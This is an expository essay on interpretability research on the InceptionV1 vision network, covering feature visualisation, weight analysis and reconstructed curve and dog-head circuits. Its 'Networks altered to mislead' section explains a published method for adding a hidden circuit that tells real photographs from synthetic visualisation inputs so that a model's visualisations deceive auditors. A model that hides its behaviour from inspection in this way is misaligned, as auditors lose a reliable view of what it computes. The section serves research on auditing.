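One might expect a vision system to detect curves, so success with them could come from picking an easy case. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that the researchers had not expected to find. Each responds when one side of its patch has fine detail and the other is smooth or blurred.

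The same tests worked for these neurons. In the visualisations, the contrast between fine and coarse patterns remained even with the diversity term. The dataset examples often showed a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the metal lattice of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the neuron also fired for the text of a watermark and for the boundary between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, which helped to rule out the most natural wrong answer, that it detects the edges of objects. For the synthetic test, the researchers drew patterns with two frequencies side by side and varied both the angle and the ratio of the frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the family covered the full circle.

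A neuron deeper in the network appears to respond to dogs' heads whichever way they face. Its visualisation has impossible geometry but recognisable parts of a dog's head, and the dataset examples also show dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues considered this combination already strong evidence, because the visualisation helps establish what causes the response and the dataset examples can reveal a second kind of trigger.

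Synthetic images of a dog's head are much harder to produce than those of a simple curve. Angle and radius are enough to describe the curve, while a dog's head also varies in breed, fur, lighting and expression. A 3D model can supply views from different angles but covers little of that other variety. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that some of their tests take a lot of effort for such abstract features and suggested relying more on the weights. The tests in this section are therefore hardest to carry out in full for the neurons whose meaning is most open to dispute.

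### Whether visualisations help people predict responses

If a visualisation explains a neuron, people who have seen it should be able to predict what the neuron will respond to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw either synthetic visualisations or photographs that strongly excited a neuron, along with images that had the opposite effect. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite the neuron more.

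With visualisations, participants were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with visualisations. Experts did no better than lay people, and neurons picked for their clear visualisations gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

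One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage when the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that the purpose is to explain how a network treats natural images. For the curve detectors, a more serious limitation is that the task does not separate what activates a neuron from what tends to appear alongside it. Someone who wrongly thought that neuron 379 detects clocks would still get many answers right if the test images included clocks.

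Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to address this. They took a photograph that strongly excited a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants chose the copy they thought still excited the neuron more. The task should have favoured visualisations, which are supposed to isolate the cause. Crowd workers scored 67% with visualisations, between 66% and 67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered would have scored about 63%. Visualisations therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The patches were all the same size and shape, so they often could not cover exactly the part that mattered.

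Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest of these studies, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which covered 767 neurons in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. They found that photographs helped more than visualisations for every network, and that none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. For two of the networks, they also made the task slightly harder by choosing test images from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead of the very top. Performance with visualisations fell almost to chance, and performance with photographs also dropped sharply.

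That last result is a good reason to doubt any description of a neuron based only on its strongest examples, synthetic or real, and to look at the whole range of activation, as Cammarata did for neuron 379.

### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether someone could alter a network so that its visualisations were wrong. They managed this by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. It contains a classifier, E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during visualisation. If F is a neuron that responds to feathers, D is one that responds to doughnuts and $k$ is a large number, the circuit works roughly as follows:

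$$B = \text{ReLU}(D - kE), \quad C = \text{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)), \quad A = B + C$$

With $k = 100$ and made-up values for D and F, the new neuron A behaves like this:

| Input | E | D | F | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic feathers | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic doughnut | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

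Neuron A detects feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the visualisations of the entire last layer with similarly misleading ones, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they gave all 512 neurons in a layer of another network nearly identical visualisations, with no loss of accuracy.

Nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 that the circuits researchers studied, so this attack is mainly a concern for auditors who inspect other people's models. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested the unaltered network. They fed visualisations of the output classes back into it and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, a visualisation of a class was about as different from photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated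 classes were, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

They also proved a general limit. Suppose someone knows a neuron's lowest and highest values and which inputs produce them. Guessing the midpoint for every other input is never wrong by more than half the range, and for neural networks in general, no other way of using this information can guarantee a smaller error. For example, a neuron whose value runs from 0 to 10 could be close to 0 for nearly every image or close to 10 for nearly every image, with the same two extreme images in both cases.

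### How much this matters for the circuits work

The proof concerns what visualisation can guarantee on its own, and the circuits researchers had not claimed that it was enough. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* stated that the method alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". For the curve detectors, the researchers also looked at photographs from the whole range of activation, since an image of the maximum leaves out intermediate values, and they used drawn curves to test separately what causes the neurons to activate. The check on unaltered InceptionV1 used neurons in the last layer, so it does not show that the curve visualisations are misleading. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore and not to confirm, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples. They cite Olah's work for the advice to combine methods.

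This reply works well for the curve detectors but less well for most other neurons. The circuits researchers sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families, and gave some of them only a few minutes of attention. They used visualisations as labels for these neurons, much like variable names in a program, rather than as full descriptions. But they thought a visualisation and a few dataset examples usually reveal a neuron's main function at a glance. The human studies give reason to doubt such quick judgments, particularly about moderate activations.

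Researchers still use and revise the method. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applied the 2017 technique to directions that stand for concepts such as "cat" and "boat". The images were sometimes hard to interpret, but they showed exaggerated features of the right concept and agreed with real examples. *VITAL* (2025) instead optimises an image so that its activations are distributed like those of real images, and includes a study with 58 people. It notes that the field still lacks thorough benchmarks and clearly defined metrics for such images.

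*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of newer vision models, shows a visualisation of each example feature beside heatmaps and the real images that activate it most strongly. It also gives people's descriptions of these features, scored for confidence and accuracy. People described some features confidently and accurately, some confidently but wrongly, and others neither confidently nor accurately.

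## Reading the weights between neurons

Knowing what two neurons respond to doesn't explain how one contributes to the other's response. To explain that, an analyst has to read the weights between them. Anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 has the sign and size of every connection, whereas neuroscientists struggle to map even which cells connect to which. But interpreting the weights is hard. Voss and colleagues compared it to working out what a compiled program does from its machine instructions.

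Reading the weights between neurons is difficult for three reasons. A weight means little without knowing what the two neurons it connects respond to. The neurons of interest are often not in adjacent layers. There are also too many weights to look at. Mixed3a has 256 neurons and mixed3b has 480, so there are 122,880 pairs between these two modules alone.

### Weight grids

The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array. Choosing the neuron to explain fixes the output channel, and choosing an earlier neuron fixes the input channel. The remaining weights form a two-dimensional grid that shows the relative positions at which the earlier neuron excites or inhibits the later one.

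For example, suppose the earlier neuron responds to fine texture and the grid is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the earlier neuron has the value 1 along the left column and 0 elsewhere, it contributes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 to the later neuron. Texture only on the right contributes −4, and texture everywhere contributes 0. The later neuron therefore responds to fine texture that is on the left but not on the right. These numbers are made up, but the weights from conv2d2 into neuron 110 of mixed3a, a high-low frequency detector, look similar. Most of the earlier neurons excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or the reverse, and the columns have a 1-2-1 pattern.

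The procedure for a single neuron is short:

1. Rank the earlier neurons by the size of their grids. One measure is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is √12 ≈ 3.5 for the grid above. Squaring removes the signs, so a strong inhibitor ranks as high as a strong exciter.
2. Draw the top few grids side by side.
3. Label both ends of each grid with the neurons' feature visualisations.

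Analysts can apply the same ranking to neurons in a later layer to find out what a family of neurons is used for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that eight of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from the high-low frequency detectors help to detect boundaries. For two related families, such as curve detectors in successive layers, analysts can arrange all the grids of weights in a table, with one family along the rows and the other along the columns.

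Voss and colleagues also sliced the array by position. The weights from all the earlier neurons at a single position form a direction, which researchers can visualise in the same way as a neuron. For a neuron that detects cars, these pictures showed windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. The method gives a quick overview, but it fails when one position responds to several very different things, since a single picture cannot show them all.

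All these readings depend on the labels given to the earlier neurons. If a visualisation misrepresents one of them, the grid will seem to support a wrong account of the later neuron.

### Factoring the weights

Many of the weight grids into a neuron look alike, and matrix factorisation can replace them with a few shared patterns. The method arranges the weights in a matrix $W$, with a row for each position and a column for each earlier neuron, and approximates it by a product, $W \approx SC$. Each row of $C$ is a channel factor, a weighted group of earlier neurons. The matching column of $S$ is a spatial factor, which gives the group's weight at each position. In one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), $C$ cannot contain negative numbers but $S$ can.

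Suppose a detector has only two positions, left and right, and four inputs, of which the first two respond to fine texture and the last two to coarse texture:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -1 & -2 \\ -2 & -1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first channel factor contains the fine-texture neurons and the second contains the coarse-texture neurons. The spatial factors show that fine texture excites the detector on the left and inhibits it on the right, while coarse texture does the opposite. If $C$ could contain negative numbers, a single factor (2, 1, −1, −2) would reproduce the whole table, but it would mix the two kinds of texture.

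The researchers applied this to six high-low frequency detectors at once and found that two factors largely account for their weights. In the visualisations, one factor showed a generic fine pattern and the other a generic coarse one. When the researchers then drew textures of different frequencies and orientations, one factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, while orientation had little effect on either.

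This showed that the detectors get their preferred angle by combining the same two kinds of input, neither with a preferred angle, in different spatial arrangements. They aren't built from earlier neurons that already had a fine side and a coarse side. The two factors don't fully capture every case. For instance, the weights from neuron 181 in conv2d2 to neuron 70 of mixed3a fit the pattern for fine texture, even though neuron 181 already detects a contrast between textures and might be expected to excite a detector along a stripe down the middle.

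InceptionV1's architecture might have made the factors look cleaner. A bottleneck between conv2d2 and mixed3a already forces these weights through a small number of neurons, much as NMF does. But the researchers found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

NMF can also be used to view an entire layer. With three factors shown as red, green and blue, each neuron's weights become one small colour picture. In the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1 and several other networks, these pictures all have horizontal stripes. Ludwig Schubert discovered the stripes by accident and thought they were a bug. In *Weight Banding*, researchers trained a simplified network on images rotated by 90 degrees, and the stripes became vertical, so they must come from something in the images. The stripes disappeared when the researchers retrained InceptionV1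 and ResNet50 without the final average pooling over positions, but persisted in VGG19. The researchers hypothesise that the stripes preserve information about height in the image that pooling would otherwise discard.

Factoring has drawbacks. A factor can be polysemantic. For a boundary detector, basic NMF puts detectors of fine-to-coarse and coarse-to-fine transitions in the same group. Each neuron may also need its own set of factors, which makes it hard to combine the analyses into a larger picture without converting the factors back to neurons.

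A factor's value before the ReLU also doesn't determine its value afterwards, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. For example, if a factor is the sum of two neurons' values, and those values are 3 and −3 before the ReLU, the factor is 0 before the ReLU and 3 after it. If both values are 0, the factor is 0 before and after.

### Expanded weights

Weight grids connect adjacent layers, but some layers are not worth interpreting. Neurons in InceptionV1's bottleneck layers are often polysemantic, so Voss and colleagues usually skipped these layers by computing expanded weights.

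Suppose an earlier neuron has weights 2 and −1 into two bottleneck neurons, which have weights 3 and 1 into a later neuron. The expanded weight from the earlier neuron to the later one is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, each of the 32 bottleneck neurons has a 5×5 grid of weights into the later neuron, so the expanded weights are a weighted sum of these 32 grids.

The researchers obtained expanded weights from gradients. A gradient measures how much a later value changes per unit change in an earlier one. In a purely linear network, the gradient is the same for every input and equals the product of the weights, so raising the earlier neuron by 1 in this example would always raise the later one by 5. The researchers therefore removed each non-linear step, or replaced it with the closest linear one, and used software to compute the gradient. This method works across several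 layers, and the analyst doesn't need to know where the program stores each layer's weights.

Expanded weights can reveal a simpler pattern than the direct ones. For example, neuron 208 in mixed3b detects a black and white centre. Its strongest inputs from mixed3a are neurons that distinguish black and white from colour, and the expanded weights to conv2d2 show that together these inputs detect an absence of colour in the centre. Weights expanded across more layers often form smooth shapes. The researchers were reminded of electron orbitals but did not know how to interpret the shapes.

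### When expanded weights cancel

Leaving out the ReLU can hide a strong connection completely. Let "left" and "right" be the amounts of fine texture on the two sides of a patch. One unit computes ReLU(left − right), and another computes ReLU(right − left). A boundary detector adds the two, so it should respond to any difference in texture, whichever side is finer. Without the ReLUs, the two differences add up to zero.

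| Left | Right | ReLUs | First unit | Second unit | Boundary detector | Gradient for left | Gradient for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Kept | 2 | 0 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | Kept | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | Removed | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expanded weight from the left input is 1 × 1 through the first unit plus (−1) × 1 through the second, which is 0. The expanded weight from the right input is also 0. Someone who looked only at these weights would conclude that fine texture has no influence on the boundary detector, even though the detector responds only to texture.

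This happens in InceptionV1. Neuron 345 in mixed3b detects vertical boundaries, and high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a excite it strongly, whether they respond to finer detail on the left or on the right. Neurons two layers back, such as neuron 89 in conv2d2, strongly influence those detectors, but this influence nearly vanishes in the expanded weights to neuron 345. The direct weights into and out of mixed3a show the influence clearly.

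Voss and colleagues suggested some remedies but left them for later work. One is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce, which is +1 for either side in the example. Another is to keep the ReLUs and compute the gradient on a particular image. A third is to collect gradients over many images and factor them. In the example, factoring could recover the two cases (1, −1) and (−1, 1) that cancel when added.

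### The long tail of small weights

Ranking grids by size leaves most of them unexamined. Voss and colleagues found a long tail of small weights that was impractical to inspect, and they did not know how much it contributed to the computation. Many small weights can together contribute more than a large one. For example, 1,000 weights of 0.01 from neurons with the value 1 contribute 10, twice as much as one weight of 5. Voss and colleagues thought that polysemantic neurons might depend on the tail in important ways, and they hoped that sparse networks would help. Researchers have since trained weight-sparse transformers, but these don't show what small weights do in an ordinary network.

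Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured this for a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They described the MLP with 4,096 learned features that are easier to interpret than its neurons. Then they multiplied out the paths between input tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave 331 million expanded weights, which they call virtual weights. They scored each weight on its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much worse the predictions become without it.

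A weight's size was an unreliable guide to its effect. For the token "IN", the largest direct weight favoured the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight could only make predictions worse, but other paths usually outweighed it. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. They arise because all the features pass information through a vector of only 256 numbers, so the model cannot set every connection independently. A feature that responds to line breaks had its largest positive weights from positions in the text, but a second path, through attention, almost cancelled them. Reading one set of weights alone would therefore have misled the analyst. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights were helpful.

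The model performed almost as well without most of its expanded weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, meaning the probability of the correct next token fell by around 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones hurt performance much more. However, almost half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, and even strict filtering left tens of millions to interpret.

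The bottlenecks in InceptionV1 could create similar interference. Between mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, there are 256 × 96 × 25 = 614,400 expanded weights, but they come from only 84,992 trained weights. Many expanded weights might therefore be side effects of compression. Turner and colleagues did not test image networks, so it is unclear how common such side effects are there. Still, their results are a reason to check the effect of a large expanded weight before including it in a circuit.

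### Layers without a ReLU

Another way to avoid the error from ignoring the ReLU is to train a network without one. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used bilinear layers, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs:

$$(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = x^T Q x, \quad Q = \tfrac{1}{2}(wv^T + vw^T)$$

The matrix $Q$ contains a weight for every pair of inputs. It is symmetric, so one can split it exactly into perpendicular directions $q_i$ (its eigenvectors) with strengths $\lambda_i$ (its eigenvalues), and the output is $\sum_i \lambda_i (q_i \cdot x)^2$. A boundary detector is easy to read in this form. Let $w$ and $v$ both be (1, −1), so that the neuron computes (left − right)². Then

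$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The only direction with a nonzero strength is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with strength 2. For left = 3 and right = 1, the output is $2 \times (2/\sqrt{2})^2 = 4$, and swapping the two values gives the same result. We can read directly from the weights that the neuron detects a difference between left and right, whichever is larger.

Pearce and colleagues trained small bilinear networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For each class, only a few of the 512 directions had large strengths. The strongest positive directions for the digit 5 detected the horizontal stroke at the top. Keeping only a handful of directions per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. They also attempted a public challenge to work out a hidden rule from a trained classifier. The rule was whether an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative.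 They trained a bilinear network on the same task and could read the rule from one direction without using any images, but the method did not work on the original network.

Deeper networks are harder to analyze because the method needs meaningful output directions to start from. In a six-layer language model, Pearce and colleagues got these from features learned on a dataset. They found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not", but said they had cherry-picked it. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) extends the method to convolutional layers, where the directions become small filters. Neither version of the method can explain InceptionV1 as it stands, because its layers use ReLUs.

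### Splitting the weights into components

Weight grids start from single neurons. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, partly because so many neurons are polysemantic. Parameter decomposition instead looks for the parts of a weight matrix that work together. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version and discusses NMF and expanded weights as related earlier work.

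Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^T$$

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each component as reading one direction, $v_c$, from its input and writing another, $u_c$, to its output. The two units that feed the boundary detector need only one component, with $u = v = (1, -1)$. It reads left − right, then adds the result to the first unit and subtracts it from the second. Removing this component while keeping the ReLUs reduces the boundary detector's output from 2 to 0, which reveals the influence that was not visible in the expanded weights.

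NMF looks for factors that reproduce the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues also train their components so that each input should need as few of them as possible, and removing any combination of the others should barely change the output. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combinations whose removal changes the output most. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The components were about as interpretable as features learned from activations, and many spanned several attention heads. As a proof of concept, they also used the components to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

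It is less clear whether the method works for larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features*, which proposes an alternative, reports that the components become uninterpretable in larger models and are poor for editing. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, had more success by decomposing only the weights used for chosen inputs and grouping everything else into one large component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, using about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they removed or changed memorised sequences with very little effect on other text.

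Most of this work concerns language models, but *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) also reads circuits from the weights of vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. Even with better components, researchers would still need to check which connections matter. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference when researchers multiply parameter components from different layers to see how those components interact.

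## Circuits reconstructed in InceptionV1

The circuits researchers traced two circuits in InceptionV1 in particular detail. One builds the ten curve detectors in mixed3b out of edges and lines. The other builds a neuron that responds to a dog's head whichever way the dog is facing.

### The curve circuit

InceptionV1 takes five layers to get from pixels to the curve detectors in mixed3b. Many neurons in the first layer are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripes at one angle. The next layers combine these into rough lines, then into cleaner lines and small curves. Mixed3b then combines lines and small curves into larger curves.

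In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) describe two kinds of small curve detector in conv2d2. "Concentric curves" detectors respond most strongly to several nested curves with the same orientation, which the researchers think helps later detectors accept a wide range of radii. "Combed edges" detectors respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. They feed into the later curve detectors and contribute to the unexplained combing in the visualisations.

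At each stage, the weights are positive along the shape that the later neuron detects. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with two curve detectors, one in mixed3a and one in mixed3b, that respond most strongly to curves at the same angle. In the 5×5 grid of expanded weights connecting them, the large positive weights trace a curve, and the weights around it are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore responds to a small piece of curve at every point along a longer one. The weights from early detectors for the opposite curve are negative along the same path.

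Here is a made-up grid for a neuron that detects an arch (∩), with weights from an early arch detector:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose an early bowl detector (∪) has a weight of −2 at each of the five positions on the arch and 0 elsewhere. The early detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, so let each have the value 1 for its own curve and 0.3 for the opposite one. The first image below contains an arch along the five positions. The second contains a bowl whose flat bottom runs through the top three of those positions.

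| Image | From the early arch detector | From the early bowl detector | Total | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 | 5 × (−2) × 0.3 = −3 | 7 | 7 |
| Bowl | 3 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 3 × (−2) × 1 = −6 | −4.2 | 0 |

Without the inhibition, the bowl would give the later neuron a value of 1.8. The inhibition would explain why the weak response to opposite curves disappears in mixed3b.

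When the two detectors prefer slightly different angles, the real positive weights are often larger on the side of the curve where the detectors agree better. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of a second trigger, but they could not rule one out because of the long tail of small weights.

### Equivariance

Ten detectors might have needed ten explanations. In fact, the same explanation works for all of them once it is rotated. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance: transforming the input has the same effect as switching the neurons around. For a function $f$ and a transformation $g$, the definition is

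$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

If four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart have the values (5, 1, 0, 1) for an image, rotating the image by 90 degrees changes them to (1, 5, 1, 0). Each value moves to the next detector.

For this to happen, the weights need a matching symmetry:

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are features at particular positions, and $T$ rotates both the features and their positions. For example, rotating the arch detector by 90 degrees gives a detector for a curve shaped like a closing bracket. Its main input comes from the early detector for that shape, and its grid of positive weights is also rotated by 90 degrees. An analyst looking at the full table of weights could easily miss this pattern without sorting the neurons by angle.

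The researchers distinguished three kinds of circuit according to where the symmetry appears. ("Invariant" here means that a feature stays the same under the transformation.)

| Kind | Example | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant to equivariant | Fine and coarse texture feed the high-low frequency detectors | The same two inputs appear in rotated arrangements |
| Equivariant to invariant | Green-purple contrast detectors at several angles feed a neuron for green surrounded by purple | The pattern above, with inputs and outputs swapped |
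| Equivariant to equivariant | Early curves feed later curves | Both the choice of input and its arrangement rotate |

Rotation is most common in the early layers. In the middle layers, mirrored pairs become common, such as neurons for dog snouts facing left and right. Families of neurons can also vary in scale or colour. For instance, mixed3a combines small curves into a small circle detector, and mixed4a repeats the pattern with large curves and a large circle detector.

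Equivariance saves a lot of work because an analyst can study one neuron in a family instead of every copy. But the analyst has to find the families first, and the copies are not exact. Some families are missing a member, and a single neuron can have unusual connections that an analyst would overlook by treating it as a copy. The researchers illustrated the curve circuit with four of the ten detectors, chosen for their especially clean weights and even spacing, so the illustration doesn't establish how closely equivariance holds across all ten.

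They also tested their understanding by training a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. They expected it to learn the families they had seen in InceptionV1, and in mixed3b they found counterparts of the curve, boundary and fur detectors, among others. The design forced the rotated copies to exist, so only the network's use of them for the same features is informative. The network classified images very badly, though, because nobody had tuned it.

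### The dog head circuit

InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads through two pathways, one for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. The pathways mirror each other over three layers, and each inhibits the other at every step. In the fourth layer, neurons that receive excitation from both pathways respond to heads facing either way. This structure surprised Olah and colleagues because a network could detect dogs' heads more simply, from eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

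To see what the mutual inhibition does, suppose that in each of two steps, each pathway subtracts half the other's value from its own, applies a ReLU, and passes the result to the next layer. The final neuron then adds the two values.

| Evidence for a head facing left, right | After one step | After two steps | Final neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| 3, 2 | 2, 0.5 | 1.75, 0 | 1.75 |
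| 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the network starts with almost as much evidence for one direction as for the other and ends with evidence for only one. In the third row, equal evidence for both directions produces a weaker response than clear evidence for one. A detector that only added up eyes, fur and snouts would respond more strongly to both. Olah and colleagues therefore compare the circuit to exclusive or, although in this example evidence for both directions weakens the response without reducing it to zero.

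The spatial arrangement of the weights also makes sense. Some neurons detect a head together with a neck, and their weights from earlier head detectors are positive only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the area where a head excites the neuron extends from the centre in a different direction for each pathway, so heads facing left and right can both activate the neuron at the position of the snout.

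The network detects each case separately and then joins them, a pattern Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases." Eyes, fur and other parts also influence the later head detectors through more direct connections that bypass the two pathways.

### Motifs and systems biology

Equivariance and unioning over cases are both circuit motifs, abstract patterns that recur in many circuits. A third is superposition, which Olah and colleagues saw when a car detector's signal was spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. They took the word "motif" from systems biology, where it refers to a recurring pattern in a complex network, such as a network of genes that regulate one another. Understanding a motif helps biologists understand every network that contains it. Cammarata brought the idea to the project, and Olah and colleagues thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits.

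The analogy with biology is limited, however, because biologists can search for motifs systematically thanks to the sparsity of the networks they study. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 workshop talk, Olah asks whether a similar search could work for neural networks. Nearly every neuron in InceptionV1 has some connection to every neuron in the next layer, so the wiring diagram alone contains almost any pattern one might look for. Analysts can identify motifs only after deciding which weights are large enough to count and which neurons belong together. The researchers recognised their motifs by looking at features and weights, which is reasonable at an early stage but makes it hard to say how common each motif is.

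### Weight banding

Some patterns span a whole layer, such as the horizontal stripes that Schubert noticed in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1. No individual weight looks unusual, so *Weight Banding* calls the stripes a structural phenomenon and compares them to those of muscle tissue under a microscope.

The stripes appeared in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, which all pool over positions before their fully connected layers. They did not appear in AlexNet, which has no such pooling step. AlexNet's first fully connected layer can weight each position separately, and its weights vary strongly with height in the image. The filters therefore do not have to store height, which fits the researchers' hypothesis about pooling.

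A column of four positions shows how a filter could store height. Suppose a neuron for blue has the values 1, 1, 0, 0 from top to bottom in one image and 0, 0, 1, 1 in another. The average is 0.5 for both, so pooling removes the difference between blue at the top and blue at the bottom. A filter with the weights 1, 0, −1 from top to bottom gives 1 and 1 for the first image, and −1 and −1 for the second, which the ReLU turns into 0. The averages are then 1 and 0. A two-dimensional version of this filter, with identical weights across each row, would have horizontal bands.

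The researchers tested the explanation on a simplified network that reliably produces the stripes. Removing the final pooling step made the stripes disappear, but it also gave the fully connected layer 49 times as many parameters, and the network overfitted its training images. Another version averaged only across each row, which preserved height. The stripes disappeared from the last layer, as expected, but to the researchers' surprise, clear stripes remained in the layer before it. This result, along with the stripes that remained in VGG19 after pooling was removed, suggests that the final pooling step is an important cause but not the whole explanation.

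Research on weight banding connected a choice made by the network's designers to a visible pattern in its weights, which the study of small circuits had not done. It didn't show which features or classes depend on the information about height. The researchers could not say whether the stripes are good or bad for the network, and they recommended no design change.

### A hand-written copy of the curve circuit

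A correct account of the curve circuit should let someone build a curve detector without copying the trained weights. Olah did this, and Cammarata extended the result for *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). A short Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in a family of curve detectors. The circuit they had worked out has around 50,000 parameters, most of which follow from a few rules because rotating one template produces a whole family of neurons.

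The researchers compared the copy with the original by drawing curves with many radii and orientations and recording how both sets of detectors responded. The artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across this range. This is strong evidence for the explanation behind the copy, because a plausible explanation of a few weight grids could easily leave out something essential, and a network built from it would probably fail.

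The researchers took the copy's algorithm from InceptionV1's trained weights, which show that the network contains this wiring. The copy shows that the wiring is enough to detect drawn curves. Matching responses alone wouldn't prove that the two networks use the same algorithm, since different circuits can compute the same thing.

The hand-written curve detectors work poorly when colour and texture change, which makes little difference to the natural ones. Some of the wiring they lack is known. In InceptionV1, colour contrast detectors excite a line detector when the colours on the two sides of the line differ, whatever the colours are, and inhibit it when the colour changes along the line instead. *200 COP in MI*, Neel Nanda's list of open problems in image interpretability, includes hand-writing curve detectors that also handle colour.

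Nanda also describes a more demanding test, in which the researchers inserted the hand-written neurons into InceptionV1, where later layers would have to use them on real photographs. This mostly recovered the network's original performance. How impressive this is depends on how much accuracy the network loses without any curve detectors, and Nanda gives no figures. He also suggests testing the circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces internal values that should not matter if the proposed explanation is correct. He expects this to be difficult because precisely controlled inputs are much harder to construct for images than for text.

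### Removing part of the animal head circuit

The other strong test changes the trained network. If the two-pathway account is right, removing a neuron from the right-facing pathway should mainly affect how the network classifies animals that face right. Olah reports that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck does cause the network to misclassify animals facing right.

In the simplified model above, removing the right-facing pathway reduces the response to a head facing right from 3 to 0, while a head facing left still gives 3. The real effect should be smaller because direct connections bypass the pathways. The prediction is useful because, if the network recognised animals from a jumble of parts, removing one detector might reduce accuracy, but there would be little reason to expect the errors to depend on direction.

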